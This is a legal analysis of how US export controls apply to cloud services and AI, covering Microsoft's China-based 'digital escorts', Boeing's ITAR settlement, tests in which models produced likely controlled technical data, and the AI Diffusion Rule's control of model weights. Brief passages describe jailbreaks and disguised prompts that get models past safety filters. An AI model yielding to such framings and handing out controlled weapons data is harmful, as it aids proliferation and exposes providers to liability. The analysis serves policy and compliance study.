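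### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held data at the department's "Impact Level" 4 and 5, which is unclassified but includes material that directly supports military operations. The department requires anyone working with its most sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft, which has large operations in China, India and Europe, devised a system of "digital escorts" to work around the requirement.

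An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a repair. A US-based escort with a security clearance picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer sent commands, and the escort entered them into the federal system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these interactions a month. The contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a plus.

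Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from viewing passwords, customer data or personal information. He conceded that if an engineer supplied a harmful script with an innocent name, the escort "would have no idea". One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell".

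Microsoft replied that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that escorts received specific training, and that it reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. It said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. The plan described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but did not mention China or foreign engineers.

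Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department within days of the first report, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. In August he announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", an outside audit, and an investigation into what the China-based engineers had done. According to ProPublica, Microsoft had also used China-based staff on cloud systems of the Justice Department, the Treasury Department and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS.

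The Pentagon still allows escorting under its September 2025 rules, but only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may work on its cloud systems, according to ProPublica. Escorts must be technically qualified, and providers must log the commands run and the escorted person's country of origin. In December, President Trump signed a defense bill barring engineers in China and other adversarial countries from working on these systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

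### Whether an escorted session is an export

The Pentagon treated the affair as a contracting and security matter. Whether it also involved exports depends on what the engineers saw, and ProPublica did not report that any of them had seen controlled technical information.

Because the engineers were in China, the ordinary rule on sending information abroad applies, not the deemed export rule. If an escort shared a screen showing a missile drawing, the drawing was sent to China, which is an export under both regimes even if the engineer was looking at something else. If the session showed only ordinary server settings and error messages, no controlled information left the country, however much power the engineer had over the system.

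Neither regime has an exception for supervised access. Supervision matters only because it can keep controlled information off the engineer's screen and provide evidence afterwards of what appeared there. An escort who does not understand the engineer's commands is poorly equipped to keep that information off the screen. Since civil liability is strict, the escort's good faith would not prevent a violation, though it would probably affect the penalty.

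Escorting has one legal advantage under the ITAR. Because the escort enters the commands, the engineer does not need a password that opens the data, and the rule on access information does not apply. Giving the same engineer an ordinary remote login would probably break that rule if the system held technical data and Microsoft had no authorization.

A command that secretly copied files to China would be a harder case. Under the EAR, Microsoft could cite BIS's view that a hacker, not the hacked company, causes the release, but that view less clearly applies when the company's own contractor typed the command. The 2011 opinion would not help much either, because it dealt with deemed exports, which happen inside the United States.

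In August 2025 the Pentagon also said that foreign engineers might be an "acceptable risk" for infrastructure support if they had "view-only" capabilities. This restriction makes sabotage harder but does not prevent an export, because a foreign person can receive controlled information by looking at it.

### Boeing's document library

On February 29, 2024, the U.S. Department of State (2024) announced a $51 million settlement with Boeing over 199 violations of the Arms Export Control Act and the ITAR, which implement it. The violations included foreign employees' access to technical data in a shared repository. Boeing had reported the violations itself, in 24 disclosures.

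According to the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter*, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded ITAR technical data 25 times between 2013 and 2017 from the Boeing Library System, the company's digital store of technical documents. The files concerned the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and two air-launched missiles, among other systems. Employees and contractors in 18 other countries, including Russia, downloaded technical data 80 more times up to 2018. The government reviewed the files and found that some of the exports to China had harmed national security.

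The library accounts for 105 of the 199 charges. The State Department charged Boeing for actual downloads, not for every foreign employee who could have downloaded files. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that gives too many people access to its systems, but it is only one settlement, and the department chose which charges to bring. The department said it would have charged more violations or proposed a higher penalty without Boeing's disclosures and cooperation.

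Two of the smaller groups of charges are relevant to AI services. In October 2019 Boeing sent technical data about the new Air Force One to five employees in India, as part of a larger delivery of technology controlled under the EAR. Someone who uploads a whole project folder to a model could make the same mistake by including an ITAR file among less sensitive ones. Boeing's Australian subsidiary also hired contractors through staffing firms and failed to add those firms to its agreements with the State Department. The department counted eight violations, although the contractors were working on deliveries to the Australian government.

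Boeing had to pay $27 million of the $51 million within two years and spend the other $24 million on compliance, according to JD Supra's *Boeing Pays $51 Million for ITAR Violations*. It also had to hire a DDTC-approved special compliance officer for three years.

### Prompts on file

A company that uses a hosted model may be unintentionally building a similar library, because each saved conversation is a document and engineers tend to paste in the material they need help with.

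The closest parallel to the Boeing case is access by the customer's own employees. An employee in Bangalore who opens ITAR technical data in the company's shared workspace is in the same position as the Boeing staff who downloaded files, even though the AI provider runs the server. A company that has restricted its drawing archive needs to restrict the workspace too, or the drawings will be available there.

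The provider's staff raise a different problem, since the customer does not choose them or know who they are. Under the EAR, if a foreign network administrator opens a log of prompts, the 2011 opinion protects the provider but not the customer. The customer can argue that it released nothing and that the provider's employee acted on his own, as a hacker would. This argument is weak if the provider disclosed in its terms that staff might read conversations, because the customer then uploaded the drawing knowing they might.

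Human review of flagged conversations makes such a reading more likely. Software that screens for weapons-related requests will tend to flag a missile engineer's prompts, so the conversations that reach a reviewer may include an unusually large share of controlled information. The 2011 opinion also fits this work less well than it fits system maintenance, because BIS was writing about network administrators, while a reviewer's job is to read and judge what the customer wrote. A provider would say that this review is a form of monitoring or screening, which BIS's wording does cover.

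The provider has no opinion to rely on under the ITAR. If a foreign reviewer reads a flagged prompt containing technical data, the State Department could pursue the customer, the provider or both. Getting a license for the reviewers would be awkward because the provider would first have to know that its logs held technical data. If the reviewers came from a staffing firm, the license would also have to name that firm, judging by the Boeing charges.

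Support staff can receive the data more directly. A customer whose request fails may copy the whole conversation, including the drawing, into a support ticket, and a support engineer in another country may open it. The data has then left the country, even if the original conversation never left Virginia. Companies can easily reduce this risk by telling employees to remove technical content from support requests.

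The most effective protection is for the provider to keep no record of a conversation after answering, so that there is no log for anyone to open. A customer relying on such a promise should check whether it covers flagged conversations, which providers may keep even when they delete everything else.

Nixon Peabody advised cloud customers to require providers by contract to keep unauthorized foreign nationals away from controlled data, but warned that "no contractual arrangement" would shift responsibility for compliance to the provider. A customer might recover damages from a provider that broke its promise and still owe the government a penalty. As a more cautious option, the firm suggested putting only uncontrolled or EAR99 information in the cloud. For controlled EAR technology, it suggested asking BIS for a license that covers repeated exports to and from the cloud.

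### Government services and US persons

A service that only US persons operate avoids most of these difficulties, because the provider has no foreign staff to whom a release could occur. Providers sell separate government versions of their clouds partly for this reason. The Microsoft affair shows why a customer should check who operates such a service. The security plan that left out the China-based engineers was for Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for government customers. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft had used a similar escorting arrangement in its Government Community Cloud.

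Microsoft's plan distinguished between screened and unscreened personnel, and the unscreened group included foreign engineers abroad. A customer with ITAR data should therefore ask about the nationality and screening of everyone who can see its data, including contractors and people who watch an escorted session. Keeping all the servers in the United States does not by itself prevent foreign staff from seeing the data.

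Complying with the Pentagon's rules does not ensure compliance with export law either. Under the rules of September 2025, an engineer from a non-adversarial country may still work on Pentagon systems with a qualified escort. If technical data appears on that engineer's screen, it is an export to his country under the ITAR, even if that country is friendly. The Pentagon and export law also classify people slightly differently. A refugee with protected status counts as a US person under the ITAR and may receive technical data without a license, but does not meet the Pentagon's requirement of citizenship, US nationality or permanent residence.

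Nixon Peabody warned in 2011 that providers and users of clouds advertised as "ITAR-compliant" would probably attract more scrutiny, because DDTC would want evidence to support the claim. The detailed logs that the Pentagon now requires from its cloud providers would be useful for this. A commercial customer could ask for the same records for any session in which a foreign engineer worked on the systems that hold its prompts.

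## When the model itself writes controlled information: the Law Reform Institute's tests

The valve drawing existed before anyone uploaded it, so its owner could work out its legal status in advance. Suppose instead that an engineer in Jakarta, who has no drawing, asks a US company's hosted model to design a component for a military radar. The model gives him dimensions, materials and a test procedure. An American engineer would need a license to email him the same pages, but no American wrote these, and nobody at the provider has read them.

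Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, both former State Department attorneys, argue in Just Security that the provider has probably exported controlled information anyway. Their article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, reports tests that support the argument.

### What the institute tested

The institute questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense articles on the US Munitions List. It assessed the answers with an ITAR expert who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC, which determine whether an item belongs on that list. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

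"At least one category" could describe a model that gave controlled information once or one that answered every question. Khawam and Schnabel do not report how many questions they asked or how many answers counted, and they describe the result as a proof of concept, not a benchmark. They also withhold the categories to avoid giving anyone a roadmap for getting around the ITAR. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The expert's opinion, however well informed, is not a State Department ruling.

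The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, which leaves open both whether they would work and whether they are legally controlled. The ITAR covers information "required" to design or produce a defense article. An engineer's missile drawing is unlikely to escape control because one fin is in the wrong place, but a page of invented numbers is not required to build a missile. Models produce both kinds of error, and the rules do not specify how inaccurate information must be to fall outside control.

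In other respects the tests probably understate the problem. Khawam and Schnabel cite research in which professional testers got past models' safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time, so a determined user could probably extract more than the institute did with plain questions. Developers have also released much stronger models since the tests.

### Control follows content

Neither the ITAR definition of technical data nor the EAR definition of technology depends on who or what produced the information. The ITAR definition, reproduced in Stanford University's *Export Controls Decision Tree*, covers blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans and instructions. Khawam and Schnabel therefore think existing law clearly reaches AI-generated text. They add that a schematic for a missile guidance system poses the same risk whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked file.

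This part of the argument is hard to dispute, because if export controls depended on who produced the information, a company could avoid them by having a model redraw a controlled blueprint.

Khawam and Schnabel call the export rules "ill-suited" to AI, but their complaint is that the rules apply to model outputs and that companies have no practical way to comply. Some readers have taken the article to mean the opposite. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites it in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) as raising "significant doubts" about whether export rules are meant to reach AI models.

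Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reached a similar view of the EAR in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The EAR covers some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and it defines technology as information necessary to develop or use the items it covers. Rozenshtein suggests that this definition "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models" when those outputs would help someone carry out such an attack.

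The theory is attractive to the government because it identifies what the user received. Regulators who treat access to a running model as an export otherwise have trouble explaining this, since the weights never leave the server. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, if the answer is itself the technology, the provider has plainly released it to the user. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the June order rested on this theory. Commerce did not refer to particular outputs or identify any controlled items that the outputs would help to make, and the license requirement applied to the models themselves.

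Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that Commerce named no such items, though the law firm thinks a narrow reading is possible, in which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive outputs. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has described the basis of the order differently, saying, according to S&P Global, that BIS had acted on its evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". Scholars have proposed the output theory, but the government has not adopted it so far.

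It would also cover less than it seems to. Mayer Brown notes that the 2018 statute defines technology as information "necessary" for an item, while the EAR uses "required", which for most listed items means peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Instructions for machining titanium may be necessary for making a listed turbine part, but they are just as useful for making a bicycle frame, so they are not "required" in this sense. Much of what a model tells engineers is similarly general, so it would be EAR99 and could go to most countries without a license.

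Even an EAR99 answer can need a license if the exporter knows it will help with certain weapons. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that these long-standing "catch-all" controls already make it difficult to use US-origin language models to help other countries develop weapons. But the controls depend largely on what the exporter knows, and a provider may not know about the weapons use until its monitoring software flags the conversation.

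There may also be a constitutional objection. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give model outputs "some degree of protection". A court that accepted this would still have to explain why generated text deserves more protection than an engineer's own writing, which both regimes have controlled for decades.

### Whether the answer was already public

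Developers train their models largely on public text, and neither regime controls information that the public can already get. A provider could therefore argue that its model merely repeats public information. Khawam and Schnabel accept in Just Security that this will be true of many outputs, but argue that it will not be true of all.

The Institute's main reason is that models can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce information that appears in no single source. This argument is strong when the model has worked out something new, just as an engineer's original radar design is not public merely because she learned her trade from textbooks. It is weaker when the model has only gathered published facts into a convenient order, because each fact is still public and neither regime's definition marks the point at which a good summary becomes new information. A cautious provider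 would treat a step-by-step procedure assembled from twenty published papers as possibly controlled, though a provider defending itself in court would argue that everything in it was already public.

Information may also be published under the EAR without being in the public domain under the ITAR, whose list of channels is narrower. This matters for models because much of their training text comes from the web. If a model repeats a hobbyist's web page about missile fins, the EAR probably does not control the answer, but the provider cannot rule out control under the ITAR.

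Khawam and Schnabel also argue that a model's answers don't become public just because the model is open to the public, since it writes each answer for one person instead of distributing it to everyone. A provider could reply that the EAR counts information as published when it is available through a subscription open to anyone, and that any subscriber could ask the same question. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a related argument about the models themselves, that the exclusion for widely disseminated software gives Anthropic a "plausible out".

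A magazine's articles exist before anyone subscribes, but a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. This weakens the subscription argument, but it also weakens the government's position. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that restricting access because of outputs nobody has yet requested looks like a control on potential access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. A radar design that the model could write but has not written is neither published nor exported, so each answer has to be judged after the model produces it.

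### Who exports a generated answer

The EAR defines an exporter as someone with authority over sending an item abroad, while the ITAR does not define the word. Khawam and Schnabel reason that the engineer in Jakarta cannot be the exporter, because he is the recipient. That leaves the company that built the model, deployed it and gave him access. The company also has a kind of control, since it decides who can use the model and which subjects to block. They call this the "most defensible analysis", a fair description given that the argument relies partly on elimination.

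The provider fits the EAR's definition of exporter badly, though. The definition also depends on who gets the primary benefit, and in its 2009 cloud opinion BIS found that the customer did. Under that reasoning there was no exporter when the customer was abroad, so the provider is not the exporter merely because nobody else qualifies.

However, the same opinion treats a provider as exporting when it sends its own non-public advice to a foreign customer. The radar design resembles that advice more closely than it resembles customer data, because the engineer in Jakarta supplied only one sentence and the provider's model generated the rest.

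The user could contribute more. Suppose he pastes in his own test results and a half-finished design, rejects the first four answers, and tells the model each time what to change. The result is then much closer to the data in the 2009 letter, which the customer produced using the provider's machines. In a long conversation it may be impossible to tell whether the controlled detail came from the user or the model. The opinion protects the provider better as the user does more of the work, but only under the EAR.

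Users can also trick a model into writing controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel say that such a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer, because civil liability is strict. BIS's 2016 hacker example points the other way, since BIS blamed the hacker for the release and not the company he broke into. The comparison is imperfect, because a hacker breaks into a system that the company meant to keep closed, while a jailbreaker types into an account that the provider opened for him. Providers also know that jailbreaks are common. A provider would have a reasonable argument under the EAR if it had seriously tried to block the subject and lost to an elaborate attack, but not if it had done nothing.

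Khawam and Schnabel limit their argument to cases where one company both develops and deploys a model whose weights it keeps. Many products work differently. For example, a software firm may sell an engineering assistant that sends its customers' questions to another company's model. The software firm knows its customers and decides what the product is for, while the model's developer runs most of the safeguards. Either could be said to control the export, and the definition provides no way to divide responsibility between them. Khawam and Schnabel also leave aside models whose weights anyone can download, and foreign models on US cloud platforms.

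The State Department could also use the ITAR's control on defense services against the provider. Khawam and Schnabel warn that a future model could act as an "on-demand technical consultant" that refines designs and finds faults in them. If a human consultant did this for a foreign missile program, the State Department would call it a defense service even if no single email contained controlled information. A provider would argue that software is not a person and that no US person knowingly helped anyone. The department does not appear to have said whether it accepts that argument.

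### Foreign models that can write the same design

The engineer in Jakarta could ask a Chinese model instead. If it gave him the same design, a US company that refused him would lose a customer without protecting anything. Khawam and Schnabel take this concern seriously and name DeepSeek and Moonshot as Chinese developers that do not face comparable export restrictions.

The EAR provides for this situation to a limited extent. Under its foreign availability provisions, BIS may remove or loosen a control when comparable items are available from foreign sources. BIS assesses availability item by item, for example for a particular kind of machine tool. The provisions were not designed for a foreign model that can write controlled information about hundreds of items at once. A provider also cannot apply them itself, so the license requirement stands until BIS changes the control, even if every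 foreign competitor ignores it.

Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed the required filing with Chinese regulators by the end of 2025, but that number doesn't measure how well any of them performs a task such as designing a radar. The institute tested only US developers' models, so anyone who wanted to prove foreign availability would have to put the same questions to Chinese models and have the same kind of expert judge the answers. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to consider such comparisons when it decides which outputs matter.

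### Why a provider cannot check every answer

If providers are exporters, they need to know whether each answer requires a license before sending it. An expert can take hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, but a hosted model answers in seconds, and its provider may handle millions of requests a day.

Even a perfect technical judgment would not settle whether a license is required, because that also depends on the recipient. Khawam and Schnabel give the example of one piece of information sent to three people. Sending it to a Canadian citizen in Canada may need no license, sending it to a South African national in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden.

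The provider seldom knows which of them is asking. It may have an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, which a user can disguise with a virtual private network, but none of these shows citizenship. Under the ITAR it would also need to know about past citizenships. When Commerce ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals in June 2026, the company shut the two models off for everyone because, as Rozenshtein explains, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

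BIS told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not have to ask about nationality because the EAR does not cover the service of renting out computing power. If some of a model's answers are technology under the EAR, that reason does not apply to them.

The provider would also need to decide whether the answer was already public by searching earlier publications for the same information and judging whether the model had added anything. Current safety filters only look for dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and can miss a controlled design that the user has presented as a coding exercise or part of a novel.

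If a provider refused every question near a controlled subject, it would turn away students and ordinary manufacturers along with weapons designers, because the two regimes together cover large parts of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other engineering fields. A provider could more realistically block detailed design help in a few of the most sensitive Munitions List categories, except for customers who prove they are US persons. This would reduce the number of controlled answers but not eliminate them, so it would not satisfy a strict liability rule.

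Khawam and Schnabel point out that an adversary who uses a public model leaves little evidence that anyone else could find, unlike one who orders parts or sends emails. The provider's log may therefore be the only record of the export to check afterwards. But a customer who uploads a controlled drawing wants the provider to keep no log, so that no foreign reviewer can open it. Without logs, the provider cannot find out what its model has produced or report a violation to the government.

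### Foreign employees and unreleased models

Developers use their own models before the public does. According to Just Security, these internal versions may be more capable than the public ones and may lack their safeguards. It also reports that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the US AI workforce in key technical fields. If an Indian researcher in San Francisco gets controlled information from such a model, her employer may have made a deemed export to India.

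An AI developer is in one respect better placed to control access by its employees than by the public, because it knows who its staff are. Companies and universities that handle controlled technology already use technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how the organization enforces the limits. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that AI developers adopt them. A developer's plan would include logs of what employees ask internal models, screening of personnel, restrictions on digital and physical access, training, and regular audits.

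The method needs some adjustment because an ordinary plan restricts access to things the organization can list, such as a laboratory or a folder of drawings, and a developer cannot list what its model might write. The developer can restrict who uses the model without safeguards and search the logs for answers on sensitive subjects, but searching the logs finds a release only after it has happened. BIS's position on potential access helps, since a foreign researcher who could have asked for a radar design but never did has received nothing under the EAR.

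Safety testers are in a harder position, because they deliberately try to get dangerous answers in order to prevent a disaster. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the leading experts are Canadian, British or European. If a model gives a Canadian tester controlled information about a toxin, or an American tester sends the results to a British colleague in the same country, the testers may have made a deemed export.

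The EAR and the ITAR treat these testers differently. Under the EAR, certain biological technology needs no license for nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Testers from other countries will mostly need authorization from BIS. The ITAR requires authorization from DDTC for nearly everyone, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out biological agents. Either agency can take a month or more to grant authorization, while developers often want to finish tests within weeks. Both agencies can grant authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, which would help developers that plan ahead.

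The EAR could restrict even an all-American team, because its limits on services by US persons cover any services they know "may assist or benefit" biological weapons work. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest safety testing should not count as such a service, but BIS has not said so. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", and asked for general authorizations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

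Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in potential liability, because a developer that may be responsible for controlled information its public model gives to foreigners has a reason to find out what the model can produce. This incentive works only if the developer can test the model without breaking the same law, so they propose a license exception under the EAR and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organizations, with periodic audits and limits on which foreign nationals may take part.

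### No guidance from the agencies

The law firm Steptoe (2024) devoted a section of a paper on national security law to controls on AI training data and outputs. But as of early December 2026, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) appears to have published guidance on when a model's answer is an export. The summary of BIS's November 2026 interim rule covers chips and overseas data centers but does not mention outputs.

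In a longer paper, which they summarize in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive fields and expect more of companies there than in the wider range of dual-use technology. They do not think the government can demand that no controlled answer ever gets out, because users will always get past some filters. This is a sensible plan for enforcement, but under the present rules, having good filters does not excuse a company. The agencies would have to write the plan into the rules, or at least into published guidance, before a provider could rely on it.

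That may take a while. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. A provider could ask BIS for its own advisory opinion, as the cloud companies did, but it would first have to tell the agency that would penalize it what controlled information its model gives to foreign users.

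## Model weights as a controlled item: the AI Diffusion Rule

Weights are the easiest part of a hosted model to treat as an export, because they are a file that someone can copy and send. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for them to the Commerce Control List in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry stayed on the list for 22 months. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule and has since withdrawn it, but no other published rule sets out in detail how export law could apply to weights.

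### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry, ECCN 4E091, controlled the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". "Parameters" meant every value the model learned in training. "Operations" meant the arithmetic steps of pre-training, the long first stage of training on a very large dataset, and of any later training such as fine-tuning. Collecting and preparing the data did not count.

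BIS illustrated how to count training operations using a model with a single layer of N parameters. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations to pass forward through the layer, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. Developers use the same formula as a rough estimate for large language models, counting each token as one piece of data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold.

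The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are hard to protect. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and others can reverse-engineer what they keep back. A model cannot produce meaningful output without trained weights, and someone who holds them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. BIS used the amount of training computation as a proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources.

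BIS had a counting rule for developers who might try to stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on text generated by a larger one. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating the data. If that model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. For example, if a small model takes 10^25 operations to train, and a fifth of them use such data from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26, the small model's count is at least 2.1 × 10^26, and its weights are controlled.

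### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every country, including close allies, but BIS exempted many transfers through a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It covered companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights anywhere except Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries if they stored the weights in a secure facility.

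The security conditions required the operator to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to vet staff who could enter the data center unescorted and keep the server areas windowless. It also had to limit how fast information could flow out through any interface with access to the weights, so that nobody could gradually extract them.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to companies headquartered outside the listed countries, so a Polish bank could not avoid it by receiving the weights at its London office. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were all off the list. BIS reasoned that a single leak could spread weights across the world, since anyone can copy and send them with ordinary computers.

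The rule was less clear about allied companies that did not meet the AIA conditions. In its explanation, BIS said in one passage that a presumption of denial would apply to every application for weights, and in another that a presumption of approval would apply to the listed countries. The regulation itself contained only the presumption of denial for companies headquartered outside those countries, and gave no standard for other companies.

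The rule also reached weights that had never been in the United States. Under the EAR's foreign direct product rules, BIS can control a foreign-made item if its maker used certain US technology or equipment. The new foreign direct product rule applied to any 4E091 weights produced abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. For example, a Paris company that trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on such chips in France could have sent the weights to a German customer under AIA if the customer's storage was secure. Sending them to a customer in Warsaw would have required a US license, which BIS would presumably have refused. Fine-tuning the model first, or compressing its weights to a lower precision, would not have changed this.

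### Foreign employees of AI developers

The "E" in ECCN 4E091 stands for technology, while software entries have a "D". The distinction matters inside the United States because the deemed export rule in § 734.13 covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code. Since weights were classified as technology, copying them to the laptop of an Indian engineer in San Francisco was a deemed export to India.

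American AI companies employ many foreign engineers, so BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" from the license requirement, whatever their nationality. The employer had to have its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or one of the 18 other places. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer could work with the weights without a license, although BIS would have presumptively denied a license to send the same file to a company in China.

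The exemption used the definition of a permanent employee in § 734.20 of the EAR, which requires either employment for at least a year or a long-term contract under which the person works full time and only for the company, under its direction, and signs a nondisclosure certification. Summer interns, visiting academics and contractors with several clients would generally not qualify. BIS's explanation described the exemption more loosely, as covering "persons employed by" these companies, but a careful employer would have followed the regulation.

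A foreign-owned company in the United States could be worse off. If a Brazilian firm's subsidiary in Texas trained a controlled model, its Indian engineers had no exemption, and the subsidiary could not use License Exception AIA either. Its engineers who were US citizens or green-card holders could handle the weights freely.

The exemption covered only the weights, and not any controlled technology that a model might write for a foreign employee.

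### Technology, software or object code

BIS classified model weights as technology by putting them in group E, but it gave little justification. In the same document, it described AI models as "software programs" and their weights as numerical parameters, without explaining why the parameters of a software program were technology. Regulators will have to answer this question for any future control on weights.

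The argument for classifying weights as technology is that the EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to use an item, in any form. Weights are a very large table of numbers, and a model cannot operate usefully without them. They do nothing until a separate program loads them and carries out the calculations, so in that respect they are more like a machine's settings than the machine itself.

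The deemed export rule is hard to apply to model weights for two reasons. First, technology normally relates to some other item. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing or producing certain listed computers, whereas ECCN 4E091 controlled the parameters themselves. Second, a release has to reveal technology to a person, and an engineer who scrolls through a trillion numbers learns almost nothing about how to build a model. BIS's better argument would be that the rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, which fits copying the whole file to a foreign engineer even if she never looks inside it.

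The case for classifying weights as software is that people treat them that way in practice. Developers release them in versions, and customers install and run them. But the EAR defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. Weights contain no instructions. Those are in the code that runs the model, which can stay the same while the weights change. A defender of the software view would reply that this proves little, because the weights determine almost everything the system does. The same code can translate French or find flaws in software, depending on which weights it loads.

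If weights are software, they could be either source code or object code, which has to be executable and compiled from source code. Weights resemble object code in that a computer produces them from training code and data, machines can use them but people cannot read them, and developers distribute them. If they were object code, a foreign engineer in the United States could hold a complete copy without any deemed export, and only sending them abroad would need a license.

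The comparison with object code does not fit the wording. A compiler translates instructions that a person has written, whereas training searches for numbers that make the model's answers better. Weights are not executable until another program reads them. Developers also change weights directly through further training, which people rarely do with compiled programs. That makes weights look a little more like source code, which the deemed export rule covers. The object code argument is strongest where a developer packages weights and running code in one executable file. Even then, 4E091 would have covered the parameters inside the package.

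The structure of the rule also counts against treating weights as object code. BIS would have had no reason to exempt foreign employees from deemed export licensing if the deemed export rule did not cover weights. The exemption is good evidence of what BIS intended in 2025, but now that the entry is gone, it does not bind a court deciding what weights are under the general definitions.

### Why open weights escaped

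ECCN 4E091 did not control weights that developers publish for anyone to download, because published technology and software are outside the EAR. BIS did not try to change that, and it also defended the result as policy. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the most advanced open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", mentioning small research groups that study safety and small firms that build translation tools.

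Under the rule, a US developer needed a license to send its closed weights to a single laboratory in Warsaw, but not to post them on the internet, where anyone, including the laboratory, could download them. BIS could have argued that this gap would matter little in practice because developers rarely give away their most valuable asset. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

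BIS also had to deal with private models built on open ones. A company can download open weights, train them further on its own data and keep the new weights secret. The exclusion for published information does not cover these new weights, so BIS added a separate exclusion for derived models, with a limit on the extra training.

A derived model lost this exclusion if its extra training took more operations than the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and 25 percent of a reference figure. The reference figure was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a range of common benchmarks. It was not the number used to train the derived model or the open model. BIS used the same figure in a second exclusion, which exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations, since there was no point in controlling a closed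 model weaker than one anyone could download.

A derived model was controlled if its total training, including the pre-training of the open model, reached 10^26 operations or the reference figure, whichever was higher, and the extra private training exceeded a quarter of that number. The cases below use invented figures.

| Training of the open model | Extra private training | Reference figure | Total | Controlled? |
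|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No, the extra training is below 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No, the extra training is below 5 × 10^25 and the total is below the reference figure |
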